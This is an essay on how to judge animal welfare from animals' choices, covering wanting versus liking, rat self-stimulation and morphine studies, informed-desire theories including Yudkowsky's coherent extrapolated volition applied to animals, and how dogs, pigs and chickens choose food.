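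Animals make some trade-offs between feelings. Broom mentions an experiment in which rats went down a freezing path to reach a food they liked, although other palatable food was available without the journey. Such an experiment may show how much cold a rat will put up with for a better meal. It is harder to test whether a rat would choose a short severe pain over a long mild one, because the rat would have to understand how long each would last. Participants in the "Dimensions of Pain" workshop, which looked for ways to test whether severity or duration matters more, were not confident in any single behavioural method. Several thought that combining methods would help, but agreement among methods is reassuring only if they don't all share the same bias.

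Fraser and colleagues think experiments may be unable to settle part of the problem. They ask whether keeping a sick dog alive reduces its welfare because its suffering outweighs its enjoyment of life, and they see no purely empirical way to balance the two. A hedonist could reply that there is a true balance even if no one can measure it. That may be so, but the dog's vet still has to decide without knowing it. Broom faces the same problem, since he too judges how good or poor welfare is by a function of intensity and duration.

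### Wanting and liking

Anyone who uses choice as evidence of feeling assumes that animals work for what they enjoy. Many researchers in the 1950s took this for granted. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series on the history of research into eating and drinking, describes how James Olds found that a rat would return to whichever spot on a table Olds had paired with an electric current in its brain. When he changed the spot, the rat's preference changed too. Psychologists at the time equated reinforcement (anything that makes an animal repeat what it did) with reward, and reward with pleasure.

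Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, found evidence that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain processes. To measure liking without relying on what an animal would work for, he used facial reactions to taste. When an experimenter drips sugar solution into a rat's mouth through a tube, the rat licks its lips. If the solution is bitter, the rat gapes and shakes its head. Human babies react in similar ways. Because the rat doesn't have to do anything to get the liquid, its reaction reflects its response to the taste rather than its willingness to work for it.

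Berridge and his colleagues then tested whether changing how much rats wanted food also changed how much they liked it. In one set of experiments, they destroyed nearly all of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of rats' brains thought to produce pleasure. Such rats stop seeking food and would starve in front of a full dish unless someone fed them by tube. But they licked their lips as much as normal rats when sugar reached their tongues, so they apparently still liked food even though they no longer wanted it.

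Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, can make a rat eat eagerly even when it has recently been fed. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether the current does this by making food taste better. If it did, the rats should have licked their lips more at the taste of sugar while the current was on. They did not, even though the current made them eat more, and they sometimes reacted more as if the taste were unpleasant.

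Berridge's explanation is that the dopamine system makes things associated with reward, such as the sight of food or a sound that signals it, trigger wanting. This wanting usually goes with pleasure, but it can grow on its own. To explain addiction, he and Terry Robinson propose that repeated use of a drug can make the wanting system oversensitive, so that a person craves the drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less.

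For a hedonist, this weakens the inference from choice to feeling. If an animal works hard for something in a demand test, that is good evidence that it wants it strongly, but only indirect evidence that it enjoys it. Facial reactions are limited evidence too, because a rat might show them without conscious enjoyment, which is why Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks. They also work best for tastes, and nobody has an equally good test of whether a dog enjoys licking its wound, is soothed by it, or just can't leave the wound alone.

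### Rats that pressed for a current

The kind of brain stimulation Olds discovered provides a clear example of a want that harms the animal. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave rats one hour a day to press a lever for food, and no food outside that hour. They then added a second lever that stimulated the brain. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour pressing the second lever that they did not get enough food to live on.

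By the standards of a demand test, these rats valued the current above food when they badly needed food. Someone who goes by health would say the second lever was bad for them. A hedonist would first want to know what the current felt like. It may have been so pleasant that it outweighed their hunger, in which case the hour at the lever went well for the rats, and the harm lay in the other 23 hours and an early death. Or they may have felt compelled to press the lever and enjoyed it little.

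There is some reason to suspect that rats stimulate their own brains out of compulsion. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate in response to hypothalamic stimulation also pressed at high rates to stimulate itself through the same electrodes, and that going without food often increased the pressing. Berridge and Valenstein later found that stimulation which made rats eat didn't make them like food more. So a current that rats will work hard for can increase their desire for food without increasing their enjoyment of it. The current itself may still have given them pleasure, because the test measured only their reactions to tastes.

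The starving rats show that a very strong want can lead an animal to its death, so what an animal wants most isn't always good for it. But they don't show that strong wants are usually misleading. The electrode bypassed the rats' senses, and no feeling of fullness ended the session. The timetable also mattered, because a rat that spent its hour on the current instead of food couldn't eat later. A hen that works hard to reach a nest is responding through her ordinary senses to something her ancestors needed, so the electrode experiments give us little reason to discount her effort.

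### Rats that drank morphine

Franks claims that rats in better housing avoided opioids. She cites a 1978 study by Bruce Alexander and his colleagues in Canada, but the evidence is weaker than her account suggests.

In *Rat Park*, a critical review named after the housing in the experiments, Gage and Sumnall (2018) describe how Alexander kept ten rats alone in small cages with no view of their neighbours, and 22 together in a box of 8.8 square metres with sawdust, tubes and a climbing pole. For the first three weeks, the rats could choose between water and a morphine solution, and both groups drank almost nothing but water. The researchers then gave them only morphine solution for 57 days, except for a few days when they could choose. Eight three-day cycles followed, with nothing to drink on the first day, morphine solution on the second and water on the third, again with some days of choice.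 On those days, the isolated rats drank more and more morphine, and the rats housed together drank less and less.

However, the colony rats never gave up the drug entirely, and during the 57 days they drank more of it on average than the isolated rats. The groups were very small. After some rats died, only two isolated females remained, and they drank the most morphine. Alexander's team also measured drinking differently in the two kinds of housing, weighing bottles in the cages and counting drops in the colony, so an error in either method could have looked like an effect of housing.

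Alexander's group found a similar pattern in two further studies using sweetened morphine. In one, they moved half the rats between cage and colony at 65 days old. Where a rat lived when it was tested affected how much morphine it drank more than where it had grown up. *Effect of early and later colony housing on oral ingestion of morphine*, the report of that study, links the result to the idea that colony rats avoid morphine because it interferes with complex behaviour natural to their species. If that is right, a rat with companions and things to do gives up more by taking the drug than a rat alone in a bare cage.

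But later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. Petrie (1996), in *Environment is not the most important variable in determining oral morphine consumption*, repeated the work with sweetened morphine in two experiments, each with 20 isolated rats and 20 in a colony. In the first, a computer recorded each colony rat's drinking. The colony rats drank more of the strongest morphine solution than the isolated rats did, and intake of the three weaker solutions did not differ significantly. In the second, Petrie measured drinking by weighing the containers in both kinds of housing. This time the isolated rats drank more of the three weaker solutions, but at most about three times as much as the colony rats, whereas Alexander's isolated rats had drunk up to seven times as much. Petrie could not test these differences statistically, because he had only a total for the colony.

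The colony rats drank about as much as Alexander's had, but the isolated rats drank much less than his. Petrie suspected a genetic difference, since the supplier had changed its breeding colony a few months after Alexander's last experiment. He also noticed that rats drank more of the sweet solution as the amount of morphine in it fell, which suggests that they were drinking it for the sugar. If so, the amount they drank is a poor measure of how much they wanted morphine.

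Studies of other drugs and methods have had mixed results. Gage and Sumnall mention an earlier experiment in which rats in enriched housing drank as much morphine as other rats, and more cocaine. In *Influence of housing conditions on the acquisition of intravenous heroin and cocaine*, Bozarth, Murray and Wise let rats press a lever for injections into a vein. Isolated rats learned to take heroin sooner than rats living in groups, but by the fifth week both were taking similar amounts.

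Housing can probably affect how readily rats take drugs, at least in some strains and under some conditions. This is enough to support a modest version of Franks's point, that a want observed in a bare cage may not be a fixed fact about the species. It doesn't show that good housing makes animals' wants safe, since the group-housed rats also learned to take heroin. The experiments also didn't measure whether the rats enjoyed the drug or how they felt over the following months, so a hedonist couldn't use them to tell whether taking it was good for the rats overall.

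### Dawkins's two questions

Dawkins bases improvements in welfare on two questions: are the animals healthy, and do they have what they want? She sees it as an advantage that scientists can investigate both without first settling whether, or how, animals are conscious.

Asking both whether an animal is healthy and whether it has what it wants reveals problems that either question alone would miss. The calf with a bucket of milk is healthy but lacks something it wants, while the pig in bad air is unhealthy even though its wants are met.

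| | Has what it wants | Lacks something it wants |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthy** | A sound hen with the litter and perch she chooses | A well-nourished calf that cannot suck |
| **Unhealthy, or becoming so** | A pig that stays in air that is damaging its lungs | A pig too cold to stay well |

The hen is the best off of these animals, and the cold pig is the worst off. One situation is better than another if it is at least as good for the animal in both respects and better in one. We can't use this rule to rank the calf against the pig in bad air. Nor can we use it to rank the licking dog's options, because a dog in a collar is likely to heal sooner but has less of what it wants.

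One way to get a ranking is to put health first. An owner would then have to stop a dog from licking a graze even if licking delayed healing by only an hour, and could never let it off the leash near a road, however much it loved to run. If we put wants first, we would have to leave Routtenberg and Lindy's rats at the lever. Nicol's proviso is a compromise between the two, but it leaves open what counts as severe. The remaining option is to trade health against wants at some rate, which requires a common scale. The obvious candidate is how the animal feels over time, but using it brings back the problem of comparing intensity with duration, which we avoided by using Dawkins's questions.

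Even when the answer to both questions is yes, we should look at why the animal has what it wants. Franks cites research in which pigs and horses with poor welfare were not motivated by sugar water, which animals normally find rewarding. An animal may therefore have what it wants only because it has stopped wanting things. Franks also asks whether a sow engineered to want to live in a stall too small to turn round in would have good welfare. If she stayed healthy, she would pass both parts of the test. Duncan would presumably say that she was faring well if she really felt content, while others would say that her breeder had deprived her of something, even though she could no longer miss it.

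For most animals these worries are remote, and a healthy animal that eagerly uses what it has is very probably doing well. When an animal's health and wants conflict, asking about both can still help people find a better option. If a vet relieves the itch in a dog's wound, the dog may no longer want to lick it, and nobody then has to decide whether the urge or the wound matters more.

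## Going by what the animal would want if it understood

Few owners who put a collar on a dog to stop it licking its stitches feel that they are going against what it really wants. They assume the dog would want the collar if it understood the harm licking can do. Several philosophers have based accounts of human welfare on the same idea. On these accounts, something is good for a person if they would want it with better information. The standard still comes from the person's own wants, but it excludes wants that depend on ignorance.

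These accounts are meant to repair a simpler one, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they actually want. But people often want things that harm them. The philosopher Chris Heathwood reports that many writers regard such "defective desires" as a decisive objection to the simpler account. One of them is James Griffin, who defended an informed-desire account in *Well-Being* (1986) and called the objection "overwhelming".

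### Lonnie and his better-informed self

Peter Railton worked out a detailed version in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would upset his stomach and dehydrate him further. Clear fluids would soon make him better, but he would find them distasteful.

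Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances and of the laws of nature, and with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. What is good for Lonnie is whatever Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. Lonnie-Plus can foresee both the unpleasant taste and the effects of further dehydration, and he might well choose the clear fluids.

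Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus have different needs, so Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want in Lonnie's position. Because Lonnie-Plus already has all the information, he wants no more for himself, but he may want the ignorant Lonnie to learn something. The same method works for a dog. A dog that understood surgery might not need a collar, because it could decide to leave its stitches alone, but it might still want its ordinary self to wear one.

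On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, such as his dehydration, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them for him. Lonnie-Plus only takes those facts into account. This helps with animals, because nobody can consult a fully informed dog, but a vet can examine a wound and watch how the dog reacts to itching and pain. Someone still has to decide how to weigh these facts, as Lonnie-Plus did for Lonnie. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that Railton's analysis can achieve all its goals.

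Philosophers also disagree about what makes a desire informed. Richard Brandt's test, as Loeb (1995) describes it, is whether a desire would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. Itches are a problem for this test because people who know that scratching a mosquito bite will make it worse still want to scratch it. If a dog's urge to lick is similar, information would not remove it, although a dog that also wanted to avoid pain might not act on it. Railton's version fits this case better, because someone with an itch can wish that they didn't want to scratch.

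Griffin sets a stricter standard. He counts a desire as informed only if someone forms it by appreciating the nature of its object. An article on well-being in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the reason for this with a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. He accepts that nobody is interested in the results, and he makes no logical error, yet counting grass doesn't seem to improve his life, except by sparing him the tension of not doing it. We could exclude his desire by requiring a proper appreciation of its object. But as the article points out, this requirement makes his wanting something much less important and the nature of that thing much more important. The same difficulty arises for an owner who insists that no dog with a proper appreciation of health would risk it for a few minutes' licking. The owner has already decided that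 health is worth more, so the dog's wants no longer affect the answer.

An animal can also become informed through its own experience, so that we don't have to imagine an informed version of it. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judge between two pleasures was someone who knew both. Thorpe's buffalo met this condition, and so did Dawkins's battery hens once they had tried the outdoor run. When a keeper can let an animal try each option and feel its effects, the keeper can observe its informed preference. This is harder with the licking dog, which may never connect an infected wound with its licking.

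### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to AI. He asked what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than people, and he wanted an answer that didn't depend on its programmers' moral opinions. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B.

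Yudkowsky gives four ways to explain what is wrong with handing Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed. He will look back and wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the diamond, and picked box A only because he guessed that it was inside. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

All four are true of Fred, but they may not all be true of a dog licking its stitches. The dog will probably be worse off later, but it may never regret the licking. And if licking relieves the itch, the dog gets what it wanted, whereas Fred gets an empty box. An appeal to the dog's volition therefore has to rest mainly on what it would have chosen if it had known about the side effect it overlooked.

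Fred lacks only one fact, but Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity goes much further. The AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had matured further together. It would estimate how people's wishes would develop under these improvements and act where the results agreed strongly enough, which is why he calls the volition "coherent". If the results were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should leave the question open or shut down safely.

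Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how far an extrapolation departs from what someone now thinks. At a short distance, the person would readily agree if someone explained the conclusion to them. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people who want to help a friend should keep to short distances, so if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept the friend's view. He allows some exceptions, such as parents and their children.

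By this definition, nearly every extrapolation of a dog's wants is long, because the dog couldn't follow the explanation. But a dog that merely connects licking with pain is surely closer to the actual dog than one that understands surgery. Yudkowsky's measure also includes how firm the steps of the extrapolation are, and that part can apply to animals.

### Extending the idea to animals

Yudkowsky would start from the people alive today and use their extrapolated wishes to decide whether to include chimpanzees. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the volition of higher animals should count too. In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche takes up this idea as a possible remedy for bad choices such as licking wounds. He suggests that an AI system intelligent enough to work out animals' long-term values could override the "less smart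 preferences" it had inferred from their behaviour.

Ziesche doesn't explain how the system would get from a dog's present wants to its long-term values. He more or less takes for granted that all animals have two such values, health and self-preservation. He also uses self-preservation as a safeguard, because a system designed only to end animals' suffering might painlessly kill them all. These assumptions may be sensible, but a system that began with them would judge the dog's welfare largely by its health and survival, and would hardly need to work out what the dog would want if it understood.

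"Less smart" is also an odd description of a preference, because a cleverer dog would still want an itch to stop. The actual dog's problem is that it doesn't know what licking will do.

Adrià Moret made a more detailed proposal in 2023, called Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. An AI following it would aim for what all present and future sentient beings (those that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences) would agree they wanted if they had much longer to think in better circumstances. His main reason for including animals directly is to prevent suffering on an enormous scale.

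The AI would build a detailed model of each animal's mind. It would then change the model, but not the animal, to represent a mind that knew more, reasoned better and had more time to think. Moret argues that if this is possible in principle for human minds, it is probably possible for simpler ones. Every sentient animal at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones, so the AI could start from those desires. Many animals can't reflect on their values, but Moret points out that people can't work out what they themselves would want under these conditions either. He accepts that we have no idea what a squirrel would want under them, and that its preferences might be weird.

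Yudkowsky later warned that animals' wants are so unlike ours that including them might have results we would hate, and predators are an obvious example. Moret replies that their prey's wish not to suffer would also count, and would be far stronger. He answers the objection that most people would never vote for such a scheme by arguing that animals have a democratic claim to representation because the AI's decisions would affect them.

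The remaining objection comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that adopting the values of a vastly extrapolated humanity would in effect replace the people alive now. Moret answers that the AI would alter only its models of the animals. Even if it later enhanced the animals themselves, he thinks they could survive the process, but only if the changes were gradual and the animals kept their existing abilities, their memories and many of their basic desires. He still doubts whether anyone should try to carry out the scheme, partly because a small mistake in such an ambitious system could cause suffering on a vast scale.

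Moret's answer to Yampolskiy may show that the squirrel would survive, but it doesn't show that the altered model's wants would be the squirrel's. His comparison with people is also less close than it looks, because a person who can't work out their extrapolated wishes usually has some idea of which changes would be improvements. They may want to be more patient or less prejudiced, for example. Yudkowsky relies on such ideas to give the extrapolation a direction. A squirrel presumably has no wish to be wiser, so someone else would have to decide what its model should become.

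Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem with human infants. He writes that nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming an adult, and that this aim belongs to its genes and its parents. Extrapolating only from what the baby now wants might therefore produce a "super-infant" instead of a grown person. Yudkowsky suspects this would be a mistake, but he doesn't think the moral answer is obvious. We at least know what a baby would normally grow into, whereas squirrels don't normally grow into creatures that can reason about their values.

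### What the dog would have to understand

The smallest useful change to the licking dog would be to make it connect licking with the pain that follows, leaving its body, tastes and fears as they were. Making it understand infection would take much more. The dog would have to grasp that things too small to see can get into a wound and multiply there, and that illness may follow days later, though not every time. To use this knowledge, it would also have to think about next week and restrain itself now for the sake of how it will feel then. Lonnie already had the equivalent ideas before Railton imagined an improved version of him, but a dog that acquired them would have a different kind of mind.

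Even this dog might go on licking. Suppose we could measure the relief of licking, *R*, and the later pain, *P*, on the same scale. Let *w* be the weight that the dog gives to later pain, from 0 if it doesn't care at all to 1 if it cares as much as it would about pain now. The dog will stop licking if

*wP* > *R*

If the relief is worth 10 and the later pain is as bad as 100, the dog will stop licking only if *w*, the weight it gives to later pain, is greater than 0.1. Learning about infection might correct the dog's estimate of *P*, but no fact about infection determines *w*. If we keep the dog's own *w* and it is below 0.1, the informed dog will carry on licking. If we set *w* at 1, the dog will stop, but only because we have decided that later pain should count as much as present relief. The hedonist makes the same assumption.

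A dog with such a mind might also find chasing a ball dull, resent being a pet or long for conversation. That would not give the owner of an ordinary dog a reason to stop throwing the ball. As *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* puts it, the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be "completely alien" to the person's own.

Railton's question avoids the crudest form of this problem, because the informed dog might well want its ordinary self to have the ball. But the informed dog is then much like a vet, a clever creature judging what is good for a simpler one. Its only obvious advantage over the vet is that it should know what the itch and the collar feel like to a dog.

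Connie Rosati gave reasons to doubt even this advantage in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which is about people. She argued that a life can only be known from the inside, and that how it seems from the inside depends on the character and outlook of the person living it. A single mind could hardly know every life open to someone in this way, because it would need conflicting outlooks. Even if one could, it might be so unlike the original person that they would have no reason to accept its preferences as a guide to their own good.

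Understanding may also change how the dog experiences a collar or an itch. A collar may be more frightening to an animal that doesn't know why it is there, and an itch may be worse for one that can't tell itself the itch will end. Railton concedes that informing someone may alter the wants we hoped to discover, but he thinks this calls for caution and isn't enough on its own to make us sceptical. That seems reasonable for Lonnie, but a dog's wants would change far more because it would first have to acquire the concepts.

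Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a different objection in 2016. They argued that economists who try to correct people's choices for errors in effect picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the errors would reveal what the agent really prefers. But psychology gives little reason to believe in this inner agent. Suppose a diner takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. The diner may not have made any mistake, in which case correcting mistakes will not uncover a settled preference for either.

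There may likewise be no fact about how much relief today the dog would give up for comfort next week, since it has never faced that choice in a form it could understand. Depending on how it was educated, it might become cautious or reckless. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread", one of the conditions under which he thinks an AI should not guess.

### Correcting as little as possible

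All these difficulties grow with the size of the change we imagine in the animal. A defender of informed preferences can therefore reply that the licking dog needs only a small change. We can leave its character as it is, including its aversion to pain and sickness, and imagine only that it understands what licking leads to, so we don't have to work out what a wise dog would be like.

This works well when one side of the trade-off is much larger than the other. If licking is likely to reopen a surgical wound, the later pain will probably be so much greater than the relief that the collar is justified for almost any plausible value of *w*. With a shallow graze, a small difference in *w* could change whether the collar is justified, so the owner has little basis for claiming that the dog would want to be stopped.

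Yudkowsky adds that in uncertain cases, a distant extrapolation should count more as a warning than as a positive instruction. Using a collar to prevent an injury fits this rule, but training a dog out of ball games because a wiser dog might find them childish does not.

However, when the correction is this small, we may not need to imagine a dog that understands. Murphy (1999) questions whether philosophers who base welfare on desire must appeal to what people would want in hypothetical circumstances, as most of them think. The dog wants relief today, and if the wound reopens it will want the pain to stop next week. It actually has each desire at the time, and licking satisfies the first for ten minutes but frustrates the second for days. Counting both is enough to justify the collar. The result will often match the hedonist's calculation, since much of what a dog wants when it is hurt or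 ill is to feel better.

The two approaches still differ when an animal wants something other than its own good. Heathwood notes that people sometimes sacrifice their own welfare for something else they value, such as other people's welfare. Likewise, a mother dog's informed preference for exhausting herself to feed her puppies would not show that exhaustion was good for her. To avoid concluding that it was, we would have to count only her wants about her own life, and it is hard to say which those are because she presumably doesn't separate her own interests from her puppies'.

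The small correction also leaves the problem of time unsolved. If the dog understands that licking leads to later pain but is otherwise unchanged, it keeps any indifference it has to next week, so the new knowledge may not change what it wants. The defender has to say that the dog's aversion to pain next week counts now, whether or not the dog cares about it yet. That is a reasonable judgement for us to make, but we can't derive it from what the dog would want if it knew more.

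Overeating requires a much larger correction to the animal's understanding. Before the prospect of sore joints could put a dog off its dinner, the dog would have to connect them with hundreds of earlier meals, none of which did it any noticeable harm. It would need some idea of its life over several years, which is much more than a simple link between licking and pain.

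## How well animals choose their food

An animal that learns which foods leave it feeling better may choose a balanced diet without understanding nutrition, and farm animals often do choose one. In *Food preferences in farm animals*, Michael Forbes and Ilias Kyriazakis review how well these animals choose their food. Food is a useful test of animals' judgement because scientists can estimate what a growing pig needs and compare that with what it eats. Scientists have no comparable way to check whether a hen has chosen the right floor.

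Animals learn what to eat by linking a food's flavour, smell or colour with how they feel after digesting it. The food makes them feel better or worse, depending on what their bodies lacked or already had too much of, and they eat more or less of it next time. A bitter flavour puts animals off at first, but they soon go back to eating normally if the food nourishes them. Even Bitrex, an intensely bitter additive, made no difference to how much pigs ate in the long run.

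Kutlu and Forbes showed this learning in young broiler chicks, which are chickens bred for meat. Chicks don't normally need vitamin C in their food, but mild heat stress raises their requirement. The researchers offered them two foods that were identical except that one contained added vitamin C, and the chicks ate them at random. The researchers then dyed one food red and the other green, and for six days gave the chicks each colour by itself for half the day. After this training, the chicks ate more of the food with added vitamin C when they were hot, and more of the other food when they were at a comfortable temperature. If the temperature suddenly changed, their choices shifted gradually, presumably as they learned that the other colour now made them feel better.

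A fondness for red or green can't explain this result, because the chicks' preference reversed when their need did. There is also evidence apart from their choices that they chose well, since vitamin C helped chicks in these conditions to grow and eat, especially in the heat.

Pigs do something similar with protein. As a pig grows, it needs less protein in each kilogram of food. Soon after weaning, pigs that could mix their own diet from two foods chose a diet with about 230 grams of protein per kilogram. They gradually ate more of the low-protein food, and three months later their chosen diet had 150 grams. Pigs can also correct for an earlier poor diet. In one experiment, pigs that had become fat on a food with too little protein were given a choice, and they mixed a diet with 233 grams of protein per kilogram, while pigs raised on a high-protein food chose 175. The fat pigs then put on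 fat more slowly and protein faster than the others, so their body composition moved back towards normal.

### Where the learning breaks down

The chicks with undyed food failed because they couldn't tell the two foods apart, but other animals fail because they haven't had enough time. Of eight untrained young pigs offered a high-protein and a low-protein food, four ate mostly the low-protein food from the start, three ate about half of each at first, and one began by eating only the high-protein food. Forbes and Kyriazakis report that untrained animals may eat one food, or both at random, for many days before they "discover" the other. They conclude that a test lasting a few hours shows only an animal's inborn tastes. If a dog rushes to one of two unfamiliar bowls, we learn which food smells better to it, but not which one suits it.

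An animal also has to notice the right kind of cue. Mammals are especially quick to link a food's effects with its flavour or smell, while birds can readily use its appearance. This explains why dye worked for the chicks, and why the rats described by Fraser and Matthews learned to avoid a poisoned food by its flavour but not by its colour. Position is a weak cue because a food's location usually has little to do with its contents. In one experiment, chickens were short of methionine, a nutrient with no colour and little taste, and could find the food rich in it only by remembering which side of the cage it was on. When the foods stayed in place, the rich food made up 68% of what the birds ate, enough to balance their diet. This fell to 58% when the researchers swapped the foods every three days, since the birds needed just as much methionine but had to keep relearning where it was.

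An animal's companions can improve or worsen its food choices. Young animals learn from their mothers what to eat, and chickens choose more consistently in pairs than alone. Researchers taught heifers to avoid larkspur, a poisonous plant, with a chemical that made them ill. But the heifers lost this aversion sooner if they lived with untrained companions.

Slow harm is a more serious difficulty. Rapeseed meal is a cheap source of protein, but it contains substances that can interfere with the thyroid gland. When only one of two foods contained the meal, pigs avoided that food so strongly that they ate too much or too little protein. When both foods contained it, they chose between them sensibly and ate as much as usual, and pigs given only rapeseed food grew as quickly as pigs on other diets. Some of these pigs may have had underactive thyroids, but the researchers didn't check. The pigs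 may have been avoiding the taste. Whatever the reason, they avoided the meal only when they had an alternative, so their behaviour was a poor measure of the harm.

A dog that finds a box of chocolates will often eat all of it and become ill some hours later. Chocolate contains theobromine, a stimulant that dogs break down much more slowly than people do. The dog might then learn to avoid the taste, as a rat would, but the first box may kill it. Dogs probably have no inborn aversion to chocolate either, since their ancestors had no opportunity to eat any. They can taste its fat and sugar, which for most of their ancestors' history would have been signs of good food.

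Horses have a similar problem with rich feed. A horse that breaks into a grain store or grazes lush grass may develop laminitis, a very painful disease of the tissue that attaches the hoof to the bone inside it. The horse may not go lame until a day or more after the meal, and the pain is in its feet, so it is unlikely to connect the pain with the food. Sheep seem better protected against a different danger of rich food. Concentrated feed ferments quickly and can upset the rumen, the large first chamber of the stomach, after every meal. Lambs given unlimited concentrate still take about a fifth of their food as hay or something similar, even though it is less nourishing and harder to chew. Sheep probably manage better than horses because their discomfort follows soon after the food that caused it.

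### Dogs and cats choose a balance, but not an amount

Pets, too, can be selective about nutrients. The best tests offer an animal several complete foods that contain different proportions of protein, fat and carbohydrate. If it eats the same balance of nutrients whichever foods are available, it is probably regulating nutrients rather than choosing the tastiest food. Many experiments have instead offered jars of pure protein powder, sugar and lard. *Learning of food preferences* explains that this is less informative because the animal may simply dislike dry powder or enjoy grease.

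Hewson-Hughes, Hewson-Hughes and colleagues (2012) used the better method with five dog breeds in *Geometric analysis of macronutrient selection in breeds of the domestic dog*. According to *Drivers of Palatability for Cats and Dogs*, the dogs settled on a diet with about 30% of its energy from protein, 63% from fat and 7% from carbohydrate, and the breeds differed little. Cats in an earlier study chose 52% protein, 36% fat and 12% carbohydrate, and seemed to eat no more than about 300 kilojoules of carbohydrate a day. *Cats and Carbohydrates* points out that the balance they chose is very close to what free-roaming feral cats eat.

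House cats choose a diet that matches what feral cats eat, which suggests that they have kept an appetite suited to eating prey. This doesn't show that the diet is the healthiest for them. A feral cat hunts, breeds and may die young, so a neutered house cat might live longest on a different diet. The same doubt applies to the dogs' taste for fat. Resolving it would require following animals on their chosen diet for years and comparing them with animals on other diets.

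Animals that choose foods in the right proportions may still eat too much. In *Low resting metabolic rate and increased hunger due to β-MSH and β-endorphin*, Dittmann, Lakatos and colleagues (2024) fasted pet Labradors for 14 hours, then gave each dog a helping of tinned food every 20 minutes until it left some or brought it back up. The dogs ate an average of 1.9 kilograms. Twelve had a gene variant that increases appetite, but even the 16 without it ate, on average, about twice their daily energy needs. Nine of those 16 finished by vomiting or regurgitating.

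An animal whose ancestors ate irregularly may do well to fill up when it can, provided that it eats less afterwards. A one-day test can't show whether dogs that are fed regularly do eat less after a large meal.

### An appetite that rises as need falls

A gene variant in some Labradors separates how much a dog wants to eat from how much it needs. Raffan, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *A Deletion in the Canine POMC Gene Is Associated with Weight*, examined three genes in 15 obese and 18 lean Labradors. Ten of the obese dogs but only two of the lean ones were missing a short stretch of DNA from the POMC gene. This deletion prevents the gene from producing two chemical messengers, at least one of which probably helps curb appetite. In a larger group of 310 Labradors, each copy of the variant was associated with about 1.9 kilograms of extra weight, and owners of dogs that had it described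 them as keener on food. In a separate sample of British Labradors, about 22% carried at least one copy.

Dittmann's team then tested how the variant affects behaviour. Three hours after a normal meal, they showed each dog a sausage, then sealed it in a plastic box with holes. Dogs with the variant spent more time biting, pawing and watching the box, and less time resting or exploring. But they showed no sign of enjoying food more. When offered two ordinary foods and one spoiled with lime juice, dogs with and without the variant distinguished between them equally well, although those with it ate faster. The researchers concede that this was a crude test of enjoyment. If it was accurate, the variant increases wanting without increasing liking, as electrical stimulation of the brain did in Berridge's rats.

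They also measured resting energy use in flat-coated retrievers, a related breed in which the variant is more common. Dogs with two copies used about 25% less energy than dogs with none. Hunger normally rises when the body needs more fuel, but these dogs are hungrier even though they need less. An observer who took eagerness to eat as a sign of need would be more mistaken about these dogs than about others, and couldn't discover the mistake by watching them eat.

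Breeding may have made the variant more common in some groups. About three-quarters of 81 Labradors used to breed assistance dogs carried it. Raffan and colleagues suggest that because trainers reward puppies with food, the hungriest puppies may be the easiest to train and so the most likely to be selected. If this hypothesis is right, people who wanted helpful dogs have bred dogs that are always hungry, which is an example of what worried Bateson about artificial selection.

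The hunger is still real to the dog. Refusing food to a Labrador with the variant may protect its joints but leave it frustrated for much of the day. Short rations have a similar effect on some farm animals.

### Overweight pets and their owners

About 40 to 60% of pet dogs are overweight or obese, according to Wallis, McClellan and colleagues (2025) in *Canine genome-wide association study identifies DENND1B as an obesity gene in dogs*. Raffan and colleagues had earlier cited surveys from developed countries with results between 34 and 59%. The ranges are wide partly because assessing fatness takes judgement. Vets usually look at a dog, feel how well its ribs are covered and give it a body condition score from 1 to 9. A score of 4 or 5 is ideal, and each point above that means roughly 8% more body fat. Owners can use the same scale, but they tend to score their dogs closer to the ideal than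 they really are, so surveys that rely on owners probably find fewer overweight dogs than surveys that rely on vets.

A newer study, *Behavioural susceptibility to environmental influences in obesity* (Morros-Nuevo, Salt and colleagues, 2026), used far more records. It drew on body condition scores for about 1.15 million neutered purebred dogs that visited an American chain of veterinary clinics between March 2015 and January 2018, so dogs that never see a vet are missing. The researchers estimated the risk of being overweight in each of 46 breeds and compared it with questionnaires from nearly 15,000 owners, most of them British, about how their dogs behaved around food.

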